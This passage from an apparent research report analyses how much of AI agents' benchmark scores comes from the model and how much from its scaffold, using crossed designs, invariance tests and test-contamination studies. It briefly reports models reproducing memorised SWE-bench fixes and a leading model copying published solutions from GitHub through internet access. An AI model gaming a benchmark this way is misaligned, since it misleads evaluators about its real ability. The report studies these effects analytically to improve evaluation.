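The first row is the least trustworthy because 93 of its 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. Suppose a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, and their agent is 2 logits better than average. The data can't show how much of that advantage comes from the model, the scaffold or the pairing. The method therefore divides the 2 logits in proportion to the overall variances, giving about 1.1 to the model, 0.8 to the scaffold and 0.2 to the pair, even if the scaffold contributed everything.

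The crossed runs avoid this problem, but SWE-bench Verified has only 10 models and 10 scaffolds that qualify. The scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, and leaving out the scaffold part didn't make the fit significantly worse (p = 0.11). Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more informative because more than half of its 55 models ran in several scaffolds and most agents attempted each task five times. There, all three parts were clearly necessary.

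On both benchmarks, the test rejected the hypothesis that abilities simply add. Removing the pair part worsened the fit statistic on the crossed data by more than 180, where about 4 would have been significant. But with tens of thousands of results, even a small interaction would be significant, so its size matters more. The pair part had a standard deviation of 0.56 logits in the crossed SWE-bench data and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench. On a task that an agent would otherwise solve half the time, a pairing one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance to 64% on SWE-bench and 58% on Terminal-Bench. That gain is useful, but the pair part makes up only 4–5% of the variance because the models in these samples differ so much from each other.

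The pair variance includes interaction, but also luck and anything else that differs between runs with the same labels, such as the scaffold version or the number of retries. Bulut found evidence of this by predicting SWE-bench runs whose exact model-scaffold pair had already appeared in the data. The 95% intervals for these runs contained the true ability only 58% of the time, so submissions with the same labels differed by much more than measurement error. The interaction itself is probably smaller than the pair variance.

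### How well do the parts predict a new agent?

If the three parts are a good description, they should predict agents that the method hasn't seen. Bulut compared the predictions with a simpler rule, which was to average the scores of the same model's other runs:

| Model and scaffold seen, but never together | Average error with the three parts | Average error with the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
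| SWE-bench Verified (36 runs) | 7.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (102 runs, some of them repeats of a seen pair) | 4.1 points | 4.9 points |

Knowing the scaffold didn't improve predictions on SWE-bench Verified and improved them only a little on Terminal-Bench. This fits the finding that the model matters most, but it also shows how poorly the leaderboards measure most scaffolds. When only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the prediction error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks.

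The estimates are also sensitive to bad data. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, one run of Gemini 3 Pro had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. A run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a reported score of 52.8%, but its file marked about 90% of tasks as failed. Bulut removed both. Leaving them in would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67, because a strong model that solves nothing in a normally good scaffold looks like a very bad match for it. If the other variances had stayed the same, the pair's share would have risen from 9% to 37%. Only 41 of the original 168 runs came with a reported score, so the other 127 may contain errors that this check could not catch.

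### A share describes the agents in the sample

A split such as "81% model, 14% scaffold" depends on how much the models and scaffolds in the sample differ, so it isn't a general fact about how AI agents work. For example, if scaffold effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and model effects have a standard deviation of 2 logits, scaffolds account for 6% of the variance in ability, ignoring interactions. If the sample includes only leading models, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the same scaffolds account for 50%.

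Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, provide a real example. They picked three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close together, and built three scaffolds that ranged from a bare loop to one that checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. They then ran all nine pairs twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

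| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as changing the model. The model accounted for 3% of the total variance, the scaffold for 88% and their interaction for 9%, almost the reverse of Bulut's result. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are comparable and the tasks are long. They may well be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for this because they chose similar models and designed the scaffolds to differ.

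A better scaffold could still raise scores a lot when the scaffold's share is small. If every agent on a leaderboard used the same scaffold, the scaffold's share would be zero, even if a new scaffold could double every score. The share is therefore a poor guide to the safety margin an evaluator should leave for better scaffolds. The range of one model's scores across scaffolds is more relevant. For example, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 63.4% of SWE-bench Verified across nine scaffolds. Even this range only covers existing scaffolds.

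The range of scores across scaffolds may be smaller for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, but those scores cover only three scaffolds. They leave out the plain version of SWE-agent, which had the lowest score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that omission could explain some of the narrowing.

The shares also depend on which variance is being divided. Dan and colleagues report that on SWE-Bench Pro, the model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether each attempt succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. That 9 to 1 ratio is close to what Bulut found on Terminal-Bench. Both percentages are small, but most of the variance in individual attempts comes from the tasks and from chance, so even a large difference between agents explains little of it. For example, if one agent has a 40% chance of solving every task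 and another has a 60% chance, the difference between them explains only 4% of the variance in outcomes.

Finally, nobody assigned models to scaffolds at random on these leaderboards. A team with more engineers may build a better scaffold, get earlier access to the best models and spend longer fitting one to the other. The estimated effects of the model, the scaffold and their interaction would then each include some of the team's effect. Teams may also avoid submitting combinations that work badly, which would make the interactions look smaller than they are.

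### Experiments that vary both

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing the models and scaffolds themselves and running every combination, which is called a fully crossed design. The results still depend on which models and scaffolds they choose.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used the Corral framework to run three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. It first measured the models' knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions, then used these abilities to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

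The low figure for the scaffold is to be expected because the two scaffolds were very similar. They differed only in that one had the model write its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, while the other used a structured format for tool calls. Corral also treats tools as part of the environment, so the 1.5% leaves out much of what a scaffold usually supplies. The models, by contrast, included GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

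The study concludes that scaffold engineering alone can't fix the agents' poor scientific reasoning. Some further evidence for this is that, in the domains that required the most reasoning, starting an agent partway through a successful run helped only if the run was nearly complete. But results from two similar scaffolds are weak evidence of what a very different one might achieve.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, used more varied scaffolds. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds that people actually use, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks. Each pair attempted every task three times, which made it possible to separate the interaction from luck. On average over four kinds of task, the shares were:

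| Source | Share of variance in scores |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Scaffold | 12% |
| Interaction | 12% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 18% |

The 12% interaction is larger than the interaction on the leaderboards, but chance alone would produce about 6 of those 12 percentage points with this many pairs and repeats. This is because an average over only three runs is not exact.

The experiment also shows that the answer can depend on which models are included. On tasks that required finding a fact in a long patient history, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model across all five models, but 1.45 times as much across only the three models in the paper's main results. Both calculations used the same scaffolds and tasks.

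Many of the differences between scaffolds came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of attempts that ended in an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that the agents answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw scaffold hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. Fixing a problem like this could raise scores a lot without improving the model's answers.

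### Comparing a new scaffold with a second run

Many comparisons of scaffolds run each agent only once, which makes it hard to tell how much of a difference in scores is luck. For example, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks and found that GPT-4o's score ranged from 40% to 67%. But it used only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so the highest and lowest scores differ by just four tasks.

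Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, scores with Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models.

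There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds. Some of the model's responses were cut off at the length limit, and OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, and it led in both runs. These look like real interactions between model and scaffold, which an average over models would have hidden.

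Scores can differ much more between scaffolds when one of them isn't suited to the task. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, which is designed for programming, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. Those figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), which was set up to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks under the same conditions. So the differences between popular coding scaffolds may be small only because their developers have all solved the same basic problems.

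Scaffolds with similar scores can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. In the experiment by Vats and Golev, switching scaffolds changed the success rate by at most 8 points but changed the number of tokens by a factor of 40. If an evaluator limits token use, an agent with a wasteful scaffold may reach the limit before it finishes the task, which would lower its measured ability.

### Which runs are most useful?

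Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't help much in separating the model from the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With an unlimited number of tasks, this becomes

reliability = model variance / (model variance + pair variance / number of scaffolds)

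The number of tasks no longer appears in the formula, and the pair variance shrinks only if each model runs in more scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut estimated a model variance of 2.40 and a pair variance of 0.10, so the reliability with one scaffold would be 2.40/2.50 = 0.96. But that sample included both weak and strong models. For leading models with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the model variance is only 0.25 and the reliability falls to 0.71. Running each model in three scaffolds would raise it to 0.88.

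Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and another collection of benchmarks. Rankings of complete agents had a reliability of at least 0.94 on every benchmark, but rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. These estimates are uncertain because the leaderboard didn't run every model in every scaffold. On its competitive programming benchmark, for instance, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds.

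The cheapest way to compare models is to run them all in one reference scaffold, as Terminal-Bench did with Terminus 2, though the results partly depend on the choice of scaffold. Bulut recommends also running a few strong models in every new scaffold, which lets evaluators compare scaffolds too.

With ten models and ten scaffolds, a fully crossed design takes 100 runs. Running every model in the reference scaffold and one model in each of the other nine takes only 19. That is enough to estimate every model part and scaffold part if there are no interactions, but it can't test whether there are any. In the example at the start of this section, this smaller design would mean running three of the four agents and predicting that the new model would score 61% in the new scaffold. We would have to run the fourth agent to find that the real score is 70%, and run it several times to show that the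 extra 9 points weren't luck.

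## Does a scaffold change what a benchmark measures?

A scaffold can raise the chance of success on every task, as a more capable model would, or it can help with only some tasks. In the second case, a higher score doesn't mean that the agent has more of the ability the benchmark used to measure. Researchers could tell the two cases apart with an invariance test that treats each scaffold as a group. No published study appears to have run the whole test, but related work suggests that scaffolds often change which tasks an agent solves.

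### One number per scaffold

Ge et al. and Bulut both give each scaffold a single number and add it to the model's ability. This assumes that the scaffold raises the log-odds of success equally on every task. A scaffold that adds 0.8 to the log-odds would raise a 10% chance of success to 20% and a 50% chance to 69%. Bulut also includes a term for each pair of model and scaffold, which lets the benefit vary by model but not by task.

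Suppose a new scaffold made every model 0.8 logits more able. An invariance test comparing it with the old scaffold would pass, because each task would have the same difficulty in both groups, and the estimated difference in ability would be 0.8 logits. The test would also pass, with the same estimate, if the developer had kept the old scaffold and improved every model by 0.8 logits.

An invariance test can't show whether a gain came from the model or the scaffold, so researchers also need a crossed design, which runs each model with each scaffold. They still need the invariance test to check whether the gain is spread over the tasks as a gain in ability would be, because comparing total scores can't show this.

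The assumption also limits what these models can predict. Within a single run, Bulut's model ranks tasks only by their overall difficulty, so it separates solved tasks from failed ones no better than each task's average success rate does. If a scaffold makes a particular group of tasks easy, the model won't predict that.

### Five tries at every task

Retries are a common feature of scaffolds, and they break the assumption even though they treat every task alike. Suppose that a scaffold lets the model try each task five times, that the tries are independent, and that a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. If p is the chance of success in one try, the agent fails only if all five tries fail, so

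chance of success in five tries = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* uses the same formula for up to 256 tries. The effect on the log-odds depends on how hard the task is:

| Chance with one try | Chance with five tries | Log-odds with one try | Log-odds with five tries | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | −4.6 | −3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 41.0% | −2.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 96.9% | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

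On a very hard task, five tries make success almost five times as likely, which raises the natural logarithm of its probability by about 1.6. On easier tasks, five tries mainly make failure very rare, because all five must fail.

Retries therefore change the slope as well as the level. If p is the model's chance of solving a task in one try and P is its chance in five, a small rise in the one-try log-odds raises the five-try log-odds by 5p/P times as much. This factor is about 1.0 on the 1% task, 1.2 on the 10% task and 2.6 on the 50% task, and approaches 5 on tasks that the model nearly always solves. The same small difference in ability between two models becomes a larger difference in log-odds when both can retry.

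This could mislead someone running an invariance test. If the anchor tasks all had a 50% chance of success, the estimated gain in ability would be 3.4 logits. The 1% tasks rose by only 1.6 logits, so they would seem to have become 1.8 logits harder, even though the scaffold did nothing special to them. Researchers can avoid this mistake by predicting five-try success rates from single-try results and looking for differential item functioning (DIF) only in what the prediction doesn't explain.

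Retries can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has a 90% chance per try of solving each of half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest, while another has a 30% chance per try on every task. With one try, the first model scores 45% and the second 30%. With five tries, the first can't exceed 50%, while the second reaches 83%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can likewise improve a model's results on one try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries.

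Real checkers make mistakes. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence from programming tasks that wrong answers pass the checks more often when the model's success rate is lower. As a result, retries eventually stop helping. In the CodeMonkeys experiment described earlier, the best selection method achieved only about half of the gain that a perfect selector would have. If checkers fail mostly on hard tasks, the benefit of retries will be even more uneven than in the table.

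### A search tool

A search tool may affect only some of the tasks in a benchmark. For example, a typical model might have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. A new scaffold could add 0.5 logits on every task by managing the context better, and its search tool could add another 2 logits on the 20 tasks that depend on outside information.

| Tasks | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Shift in log-odds |
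|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that need no outside information | 50% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 20 that need outside information | 50% | 92.4% | 2.50 |
| All 100 | 50% | 68.3% | 0.77 |

A statistical model with one number per scaffold would estimate the new scaffold's gain at 0.77 logits, which isn't the actual gain on any task. It would predict a score of 68% on a new benchmark of equally hard tasks, whether or not they needed outside information. The real score would be 62% if none of them did and 92% if all of them did.

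### The test, with scaffolds as the groups

The full test would have found the right numbers in this example:

1. Run the same models in both scaffolds on the same tasks, several times each, with the same token budget. Since the weights are the same, any lasting difference must come from the scaffolds.
2. Before looking at the results, read the tasks and decide which ones the change of scaffold should affect most. Here, those are the 20 tasks that need outside information. The other 80 are the anchors.
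3. Estimate how much easier the anchors have become, which is 0.5 logits. Check that their slopes haven't changed, as they would if the new scaffold also allowed retries.
4. Compare each of the other tasks with the anchors. The 20 search tasks became 2.5 logits easier, so they show DIF of 2 logits. Correct for the number of tasks tested, since some will seem to shift by chance.
5. Let the affected tasks have a different difficulty in each scaffold and estimate the gain in ability again. The gain is now 0.5 logits instead of 0.77.
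6. Check whether the remaining gain is similar for each model.

The score rose by 18.3 points. The general improvement alone would have raised it by 12.2 points, and the search tool added the other 6 or so.

The hardest step is choosing the anchors. Researchers can easily identify tasks that a search tool shouldn't affect, but a new way of shortening the context could affect every task, especially long ones. They could use the shortest tasks as anchors, but this would be a guess about how the scaffold works. If the scaffold helps all the anchors equally for a reason unrelated to ability, the test will count that help as ability.

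The number of models also limits which shifts researchers can detect. With 30 models, as calculated earlier, they can detect only large shifts on single tasks, but much smaller ones on a group of tasks chosen in advance. Repeated runs are more useful here than in most invariance tests. Enough of them can show whether a scaffold changed a task for the models tested. Finding out whether it would do the same for other models requires testing more models.

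### How close has anyone come?

Data for a first test of measurement invariance already exist. Bulut analysed 98 crossed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 26 models and 18 scaffolds, but assumed that each task's difficulty was the same in every scaffold. The full data include 33 Terminus 2 runs, so one could compare that scaffold with the others on groups of tasks.

The experiment by Dan and colleagues is cleaner because it ran three models in the same three scaffolds on 642 tasks, but three models are too few. It does suggest that tasks with slow test suites would be a good group to examine. One of the scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds, while the other two have no such limit, so these tasks should be harder in mini-swe-agent at equal ability. Two of the models had nearly the same total scores across scaffolds, but differences on particular tasks could have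 cancelled out.

Hardy and colleagues found signs of such differences. They estimated how much the difficulty of individual tasks varies between scaffolds, after allowing for each scaffold's general quality. Pooling nine benchmarks, they found an 84% probability that this variation is larger than the corresponding variation between models. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks get solved without increasing the number solved. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring DIF between scaffolds, but the estimate is an overall variance and doesn't identify which tasks are affected. It also rests on only two or three scaffolds per benchmark and leaves a substantial 16% chance that the variation between models is larger.

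Two other studies give weaker hints. Vats and Golev found that each of their three scaffolds had its own typical pattern of failures, which was similar for both models they tested. This suggests that the scaffold affects how agents fail, even when success rates are close. Ríos-García and colleagues found that success fell with both of their scaffolds as the subtasks moved from retrieving information to carrying out procedures, reasoning and checking results. But those scaffolds were very similar, so one would expect the same subtasks to be hard in both.

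In the clearest example of a scaffold changing the test, the scaffold usually dropped the answer options from the questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than 2 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and then combines the answers. Gringras checked 150 questions before the split, and 75 had marked options. After the split, at most five of the prompts in any one position (first copy, second copy and so on) still did.

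Those copies were answering an open question instead of a multiple-choice one. Gringras found elsewhere that this change of format alone could move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also used different scoring methods. The effect of map-reduce also varied greatly between models. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, compared with giving the models the questions directly. These changes nearly cancel, so averaging over the two models would hide them.

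*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the full procedure, but it compared older models with newer ones. It estimated each model's ability from easy and medium programming problems, held that estimate fixed, and tested whether newer models did better on hard problems than their ability predicted. Estimating the slope and the shift together gave an unstable result that could even change sign, so the paper fixed the slope at several plausible values and estimated the shift for each. Anyone testing a scaffold with retries would face the same problem, because retries change both the slope and the shift.

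Meng and colleagues used a benchmark without any agent scaffold. They explain that on agent benchmarks, newer models usually run in newer scaffolds, so the data can't show whether the model or the scaffold made the hard tasks easier. If each model were run in several scaffolds, the same method would work with scaffolds as the groups.

### Prompts and languages as groups

A prompt is one part of a scaffold, and it alone can change how a test works. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 University of Washington dissertation, treats prompt variants as groups. It uses the answers of five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations that vary details such as the order and format of the answer options.

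The dissertation's method, PrismEval, estimates the general effect of each prompt feature, and then how far each task departs from it. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, more so for some models than others. Only a small set of tasks had unusual shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks. Most of the effects followed a pattern, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct for prompts. But reordering the options is a much smaller change than adding a search tool, and five models are too few to show how models in general would respond.

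The dissertation also points out that a new prompt can make the question harder and the model more capable at the same time. Comparisons of people rarely have this problem, since a person's age group, for example, doesn't change during a test. Only the anchors can separate the change in difficulty from the change in capability, because a general gain in capability should show up on them too.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) carried out most of the steps above, using languages as the groups. They gave about 100 models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same general knowledge questions in seven. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was easier or harder than its English version.

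| Benchmark | Questions with significant DIF | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 48.3% | 1.14 logits |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 31.8% | 1.50 logits |

These shifts are large. With 100 models and questions that half of them can answer, noise alone would produce an average shift of about 0.2 logits. The actual noise is probably higher, because many questions are easier or harder than that and many of the models are related, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

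The choice of anchors is a weakness because Dhar and colleagues picked the questions that looked most stable in the same data they then tested, and no outside evidence shows that translation didn't affect those questions. They also tested only for shifts in difficulty, because the slopes agreed so poorly between languages that no set of questions could serve as anchors for them. A test of scaffolds with 100 models would probably have the same limits, even though translation keeps the task the same and a new set of tools may not.

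### Do rankings survive a new scaffold?

If a scaffold makes a task easier for every model by the same amount, scores rise but the order of the models stays the same. Rankings should therefore be less sensitive to scaffolds than scores are. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to confirm this with results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

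Ndzomga wanted to save money by running agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks, and tested how well the results predicted scores on the full benchmark. In one test, the prediction method had already seen other agents in the same scaffold. In another, it had seen only agents in other scaffolds:

| What was new | Rank correlation | Variance in scores explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
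| The scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Moving to a new scaffold made the agents' ranking only slightly harder to predict, but it made their scores much harder to predict. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average, even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. This is what one would expect if scaffolds change the relative difficulty of tasks. If they changed only ability, the chosen tasks should still predict scores on the others well.

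However, in Ndzomga's own results, R² fell even further, to 0.54, when 20% of the agents were left out at random, without regard to scaffold. Some of the fall for new scaffolds may therefore come from having fewer agents to learn from, or from small test groups, where scores vary less and R² is naturally lower. The figures in the table are for the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, R² was 0.74 for a new agent and 0.50 for a new scaffold.

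The finding about rankings means that some of the tasks rank agents in much the same order as all of them do, but not that two scaffolds rank the underlying models in the same order. Hardy and colleagues measured the agreement between scaffolds' model rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. They found 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.004 to 0.58. Still, a few tasks could predict an agent's rank in one scaffold very well even if the models finish in a different order in another.

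Small experiments can exaggerate such changes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that one prompting method tripled the gap between two Claude models, from one task out of 15 to three. But just rerunning one of the agents also changed its score by two tasks.

### Calculators and extra time

Even a perfect invariance test wouldn't show whether a scaffold's help should count. Exam designers have faced this question for decades because they have to decide which aids to allow. According to Cawthon, Ho and colleagues, the usual principle for students with disabilities is that an aid should make a test's content easier to access without changing what the test measures, as large print does in a history exam. They also note that research has produced few conclusive findings on whether such aids make scores fair and accurate.

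A calculator can remove an obstacle or replace the skill being tested, so its effect has to be judged question by question. It removes the obstacle of long multiplication in a question about the area of a field, but it replaces the skill if the question is 38 × 47. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, studied how calculators affected the difficulty of questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, including some questions that calculators made inappropriate. They also studied how calculators affected the use of anchor questions to put scores from different versions of the test on one scale.

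The effects of allowing a tool can be small and confined to a few questions. In *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008) concluded that most questions on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, needed no adjustment. For the questions likely to be affected, it would be enough to expect about four percentage points more correct answers. The main American survey of school achievement sorts its mathematics questions by whether a calculator is needed, optional or irrelevant, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark developers could sort tasks by tool in the same way, which would also provide anchors for the invariance test.

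Peh and colleagues are concerned with a stronger aid, an AI assistant that can do the whole task. If someone who lacks the skill can simply submit the assistant's answer, their chance of success never falls below the assistant's own success rate, which the paper calls the AI floor. The formula is

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × F

where c is the floor and F is the chance that the person would succeed through their own skill. Suppose that F is 27% for a weak candidate and 73% for a strong one. With a floor of 60%, their chances become 71% and 89%, so the gap between them shrinks from 46 points to 18.

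A scaffold can create a floor of this kind for the model inside it. In the case described at the start of the report, internet access let a leading model copy published solutions from GitHub, and a much weaker model could have copied them too. Researchers can check for this by running a weak model in the same scaffold. If it does almost as well as a strong one, the scaffold probably accounts for most of the strong model's score. Slopes in log-odds can also help researchers distinguish a floor from retries with a perfect checker, because a floor makes the slope shallower and retries make it steeper.

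Extra time on a test is the closest human parallel to a larger token budget. In *The Role of Extended Time on the SAT Reasoning Test*, Lindstrom (2006) tested whether the SAT measured the same thing in students with disabilities who had extra time and students without disabilities who had the standard time. Medindia's *Extra Time for Students With Learning Disabilities Does Not Skew SAT Scores* (2007) quotes Lindstrom as finding "no real evidence" that the scores had different interpretations.

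That result is reassuring about the structure of the test, but it has the same limitation as the example of the scaffold worth 0.8 logits. Extra time that raised every score in proportion to its loading would also pass the invariance test. The students with disabilities were also the ones who got extra time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require a crossed design, in which some students from each group take the test under both time limits.

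Another approach is to compare the scores with something outside the test. Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara (2002), in *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities*, checked how well the scores of students who had extra time predicted their first-year college grades. If the extra time had inflated the scores, the students should have got lower grades than predicted. Predictions based on both SAT scores and high school grades were about right for men and too low for women. The sample was small and the predictions relied partly on high school grades, but the comparison gives evidence about what the scores mean in practice, which an invariance test can't provide.

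### Isn't the aided skill the one that matters?

One might object that nobody uses a model without a scaffold, and that if a search tool helps an agent fix more bugs, its users don't care whether the model deserves the credit. This seems right for someone choosing between finished agents, and it is a good reason to test them with their tools switched on. There is also some evidence that aided skill is worth measuring separately. Peh and colleagues cite a study by Riedl and Weidmann, which found that people's ability to solve problems with AI was distinct from their ability to solve them alone.

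But the reply works only if the aid is as useful on the job as it was in the test. An engineer's calculator is, but a search tool that finds the published fix for an old bug isn't, because nobody has yet published a fix for a new one. The perfect checker in the retry calculation has the same problem. A benchmark's hidden tests could serve as that checker during an evaluation, but a programmer with a new bug doesn't have any. An agent that relied on them for its 97% might do little better on new bugs than the 50% it achieves in one try.

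The reply also doesn't make old and new scores comparable. If last year's agents had no search tool and this year's do, the rise in their scores reflects both better programming and better access to information. Both are useful, but someone who wants to know how the model will perform in a different scaffold, perhaps one without search, needs to separate them.

Just as SAT scores can be checked against college grades, agents' benchmark scores can be checked against results on real work, such as how often a project's maintainers accept an agent's fixes. If agents with the new scaffold do as well at work as their scores predict, the gain was probably genuine. If they do worse, some of it was specific to the benchmark.

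## Are newer models more capable, or better prepared for the tests?

An invariance test can also treat two generations of models as the groups. If newer models had only become more capable, each task would be equally hard for an old model and a new model of the same ability. Preparation for a test breaks this pattern by raising scores on some tasks more than the gain in ability would. Preparation does seem to explain part of models' scores on public coding benchmarks. But newer models have also improved at work with no answers to memorise, such as designing new tests for AI.

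### How preparation shows up in the scores

Suppose a new model could solve any task in a 500-task benchmark half the time by skill alone. If the answers to 50 tasks leaked into its training data and it solves those 95% of the time, it will score 54.5% instead of 50%. The leak makes those 50 tasks 2.9 logits easier and leaves the other 450 as hard as before, but judging by the total score, the model's ability seems to have risen by about 0.2 logits. This uneven change is differential item functioning (DIF), which researchers could find by testing each task separately.

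Training on a test's format is harder to detect. A developer might train a model on thousands of similar questions and make it 0.8 logits better at every question in the benchmark. Because the gain would be the same on every question, an analysis of that benchmark alone would count it as ability. Researchers would need to compare the benchmark with others that measure the same ability in a different format. In that comparison, the first benchmark would have a higher intercept for the new generation.

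If a developer trains a model inside one scaffold, some of its score gain may disappear in other scaffolds. A crossed design would show this as a model–scaffold interaction. But the same interaction could arise because the new model is better at using that scaffold's tools, which may be a real improvement.

Model generations are also hard to compare because their abilities barely overlap. Hardly any model from 2023 is as able as the leading models of 2026, so researchers must rely heavily on the statistical model to compare the two at equal ability. Some small new models can help because they are about as able as the largest old ones. If these models solve certain tasks far more often than old models with the same estimated ability, those tasks may have leaked.

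### Preparing every model equally

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed the first clear adjustment for preparation. By "training on the test task" they mean using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. This need not involve seeing the test's own items, and they don't regard it as malpractice. They gave every model the same extra training on relevant data before testing it, so they didn't have to find out how much each developer had already done. Newer models had outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, but this advantage largely disappeared after the extra training.

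In a hypothetical example, an old model scores 40% and a new one 55%. If both then practise on the same questions and score 54% and 57%, most of the 15-point gap came from practice the new model had already had.

The comparison holds computing power equal, so it doesn't count the gains from training larger models for longer, which are a big part of AI progress. The adjustment can also remove too much, because an old model that practises on mathematics questions may learn some mathematics, and it can't remove the benefit of memorised answers. Outsiders often can't train closed models, so much of the later research has changed the test instead.

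### Fresh and rewritten coding tasks

Developers can check for test items in their training data before they train a model. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a 2026 check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check covers only the training tasks examined, not the model's earlier training data. It could also miss tasks that teach the test's format without repeating its questions.

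*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models had memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers gave each model a task's number and revealed its description piece by piece, while human experts checked whether the answers contained details that the prompt hadn't supplied. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more convincing evidence of memorization, because a model trained on a lot of Django code could guess which file contains a bug without having seen the task.

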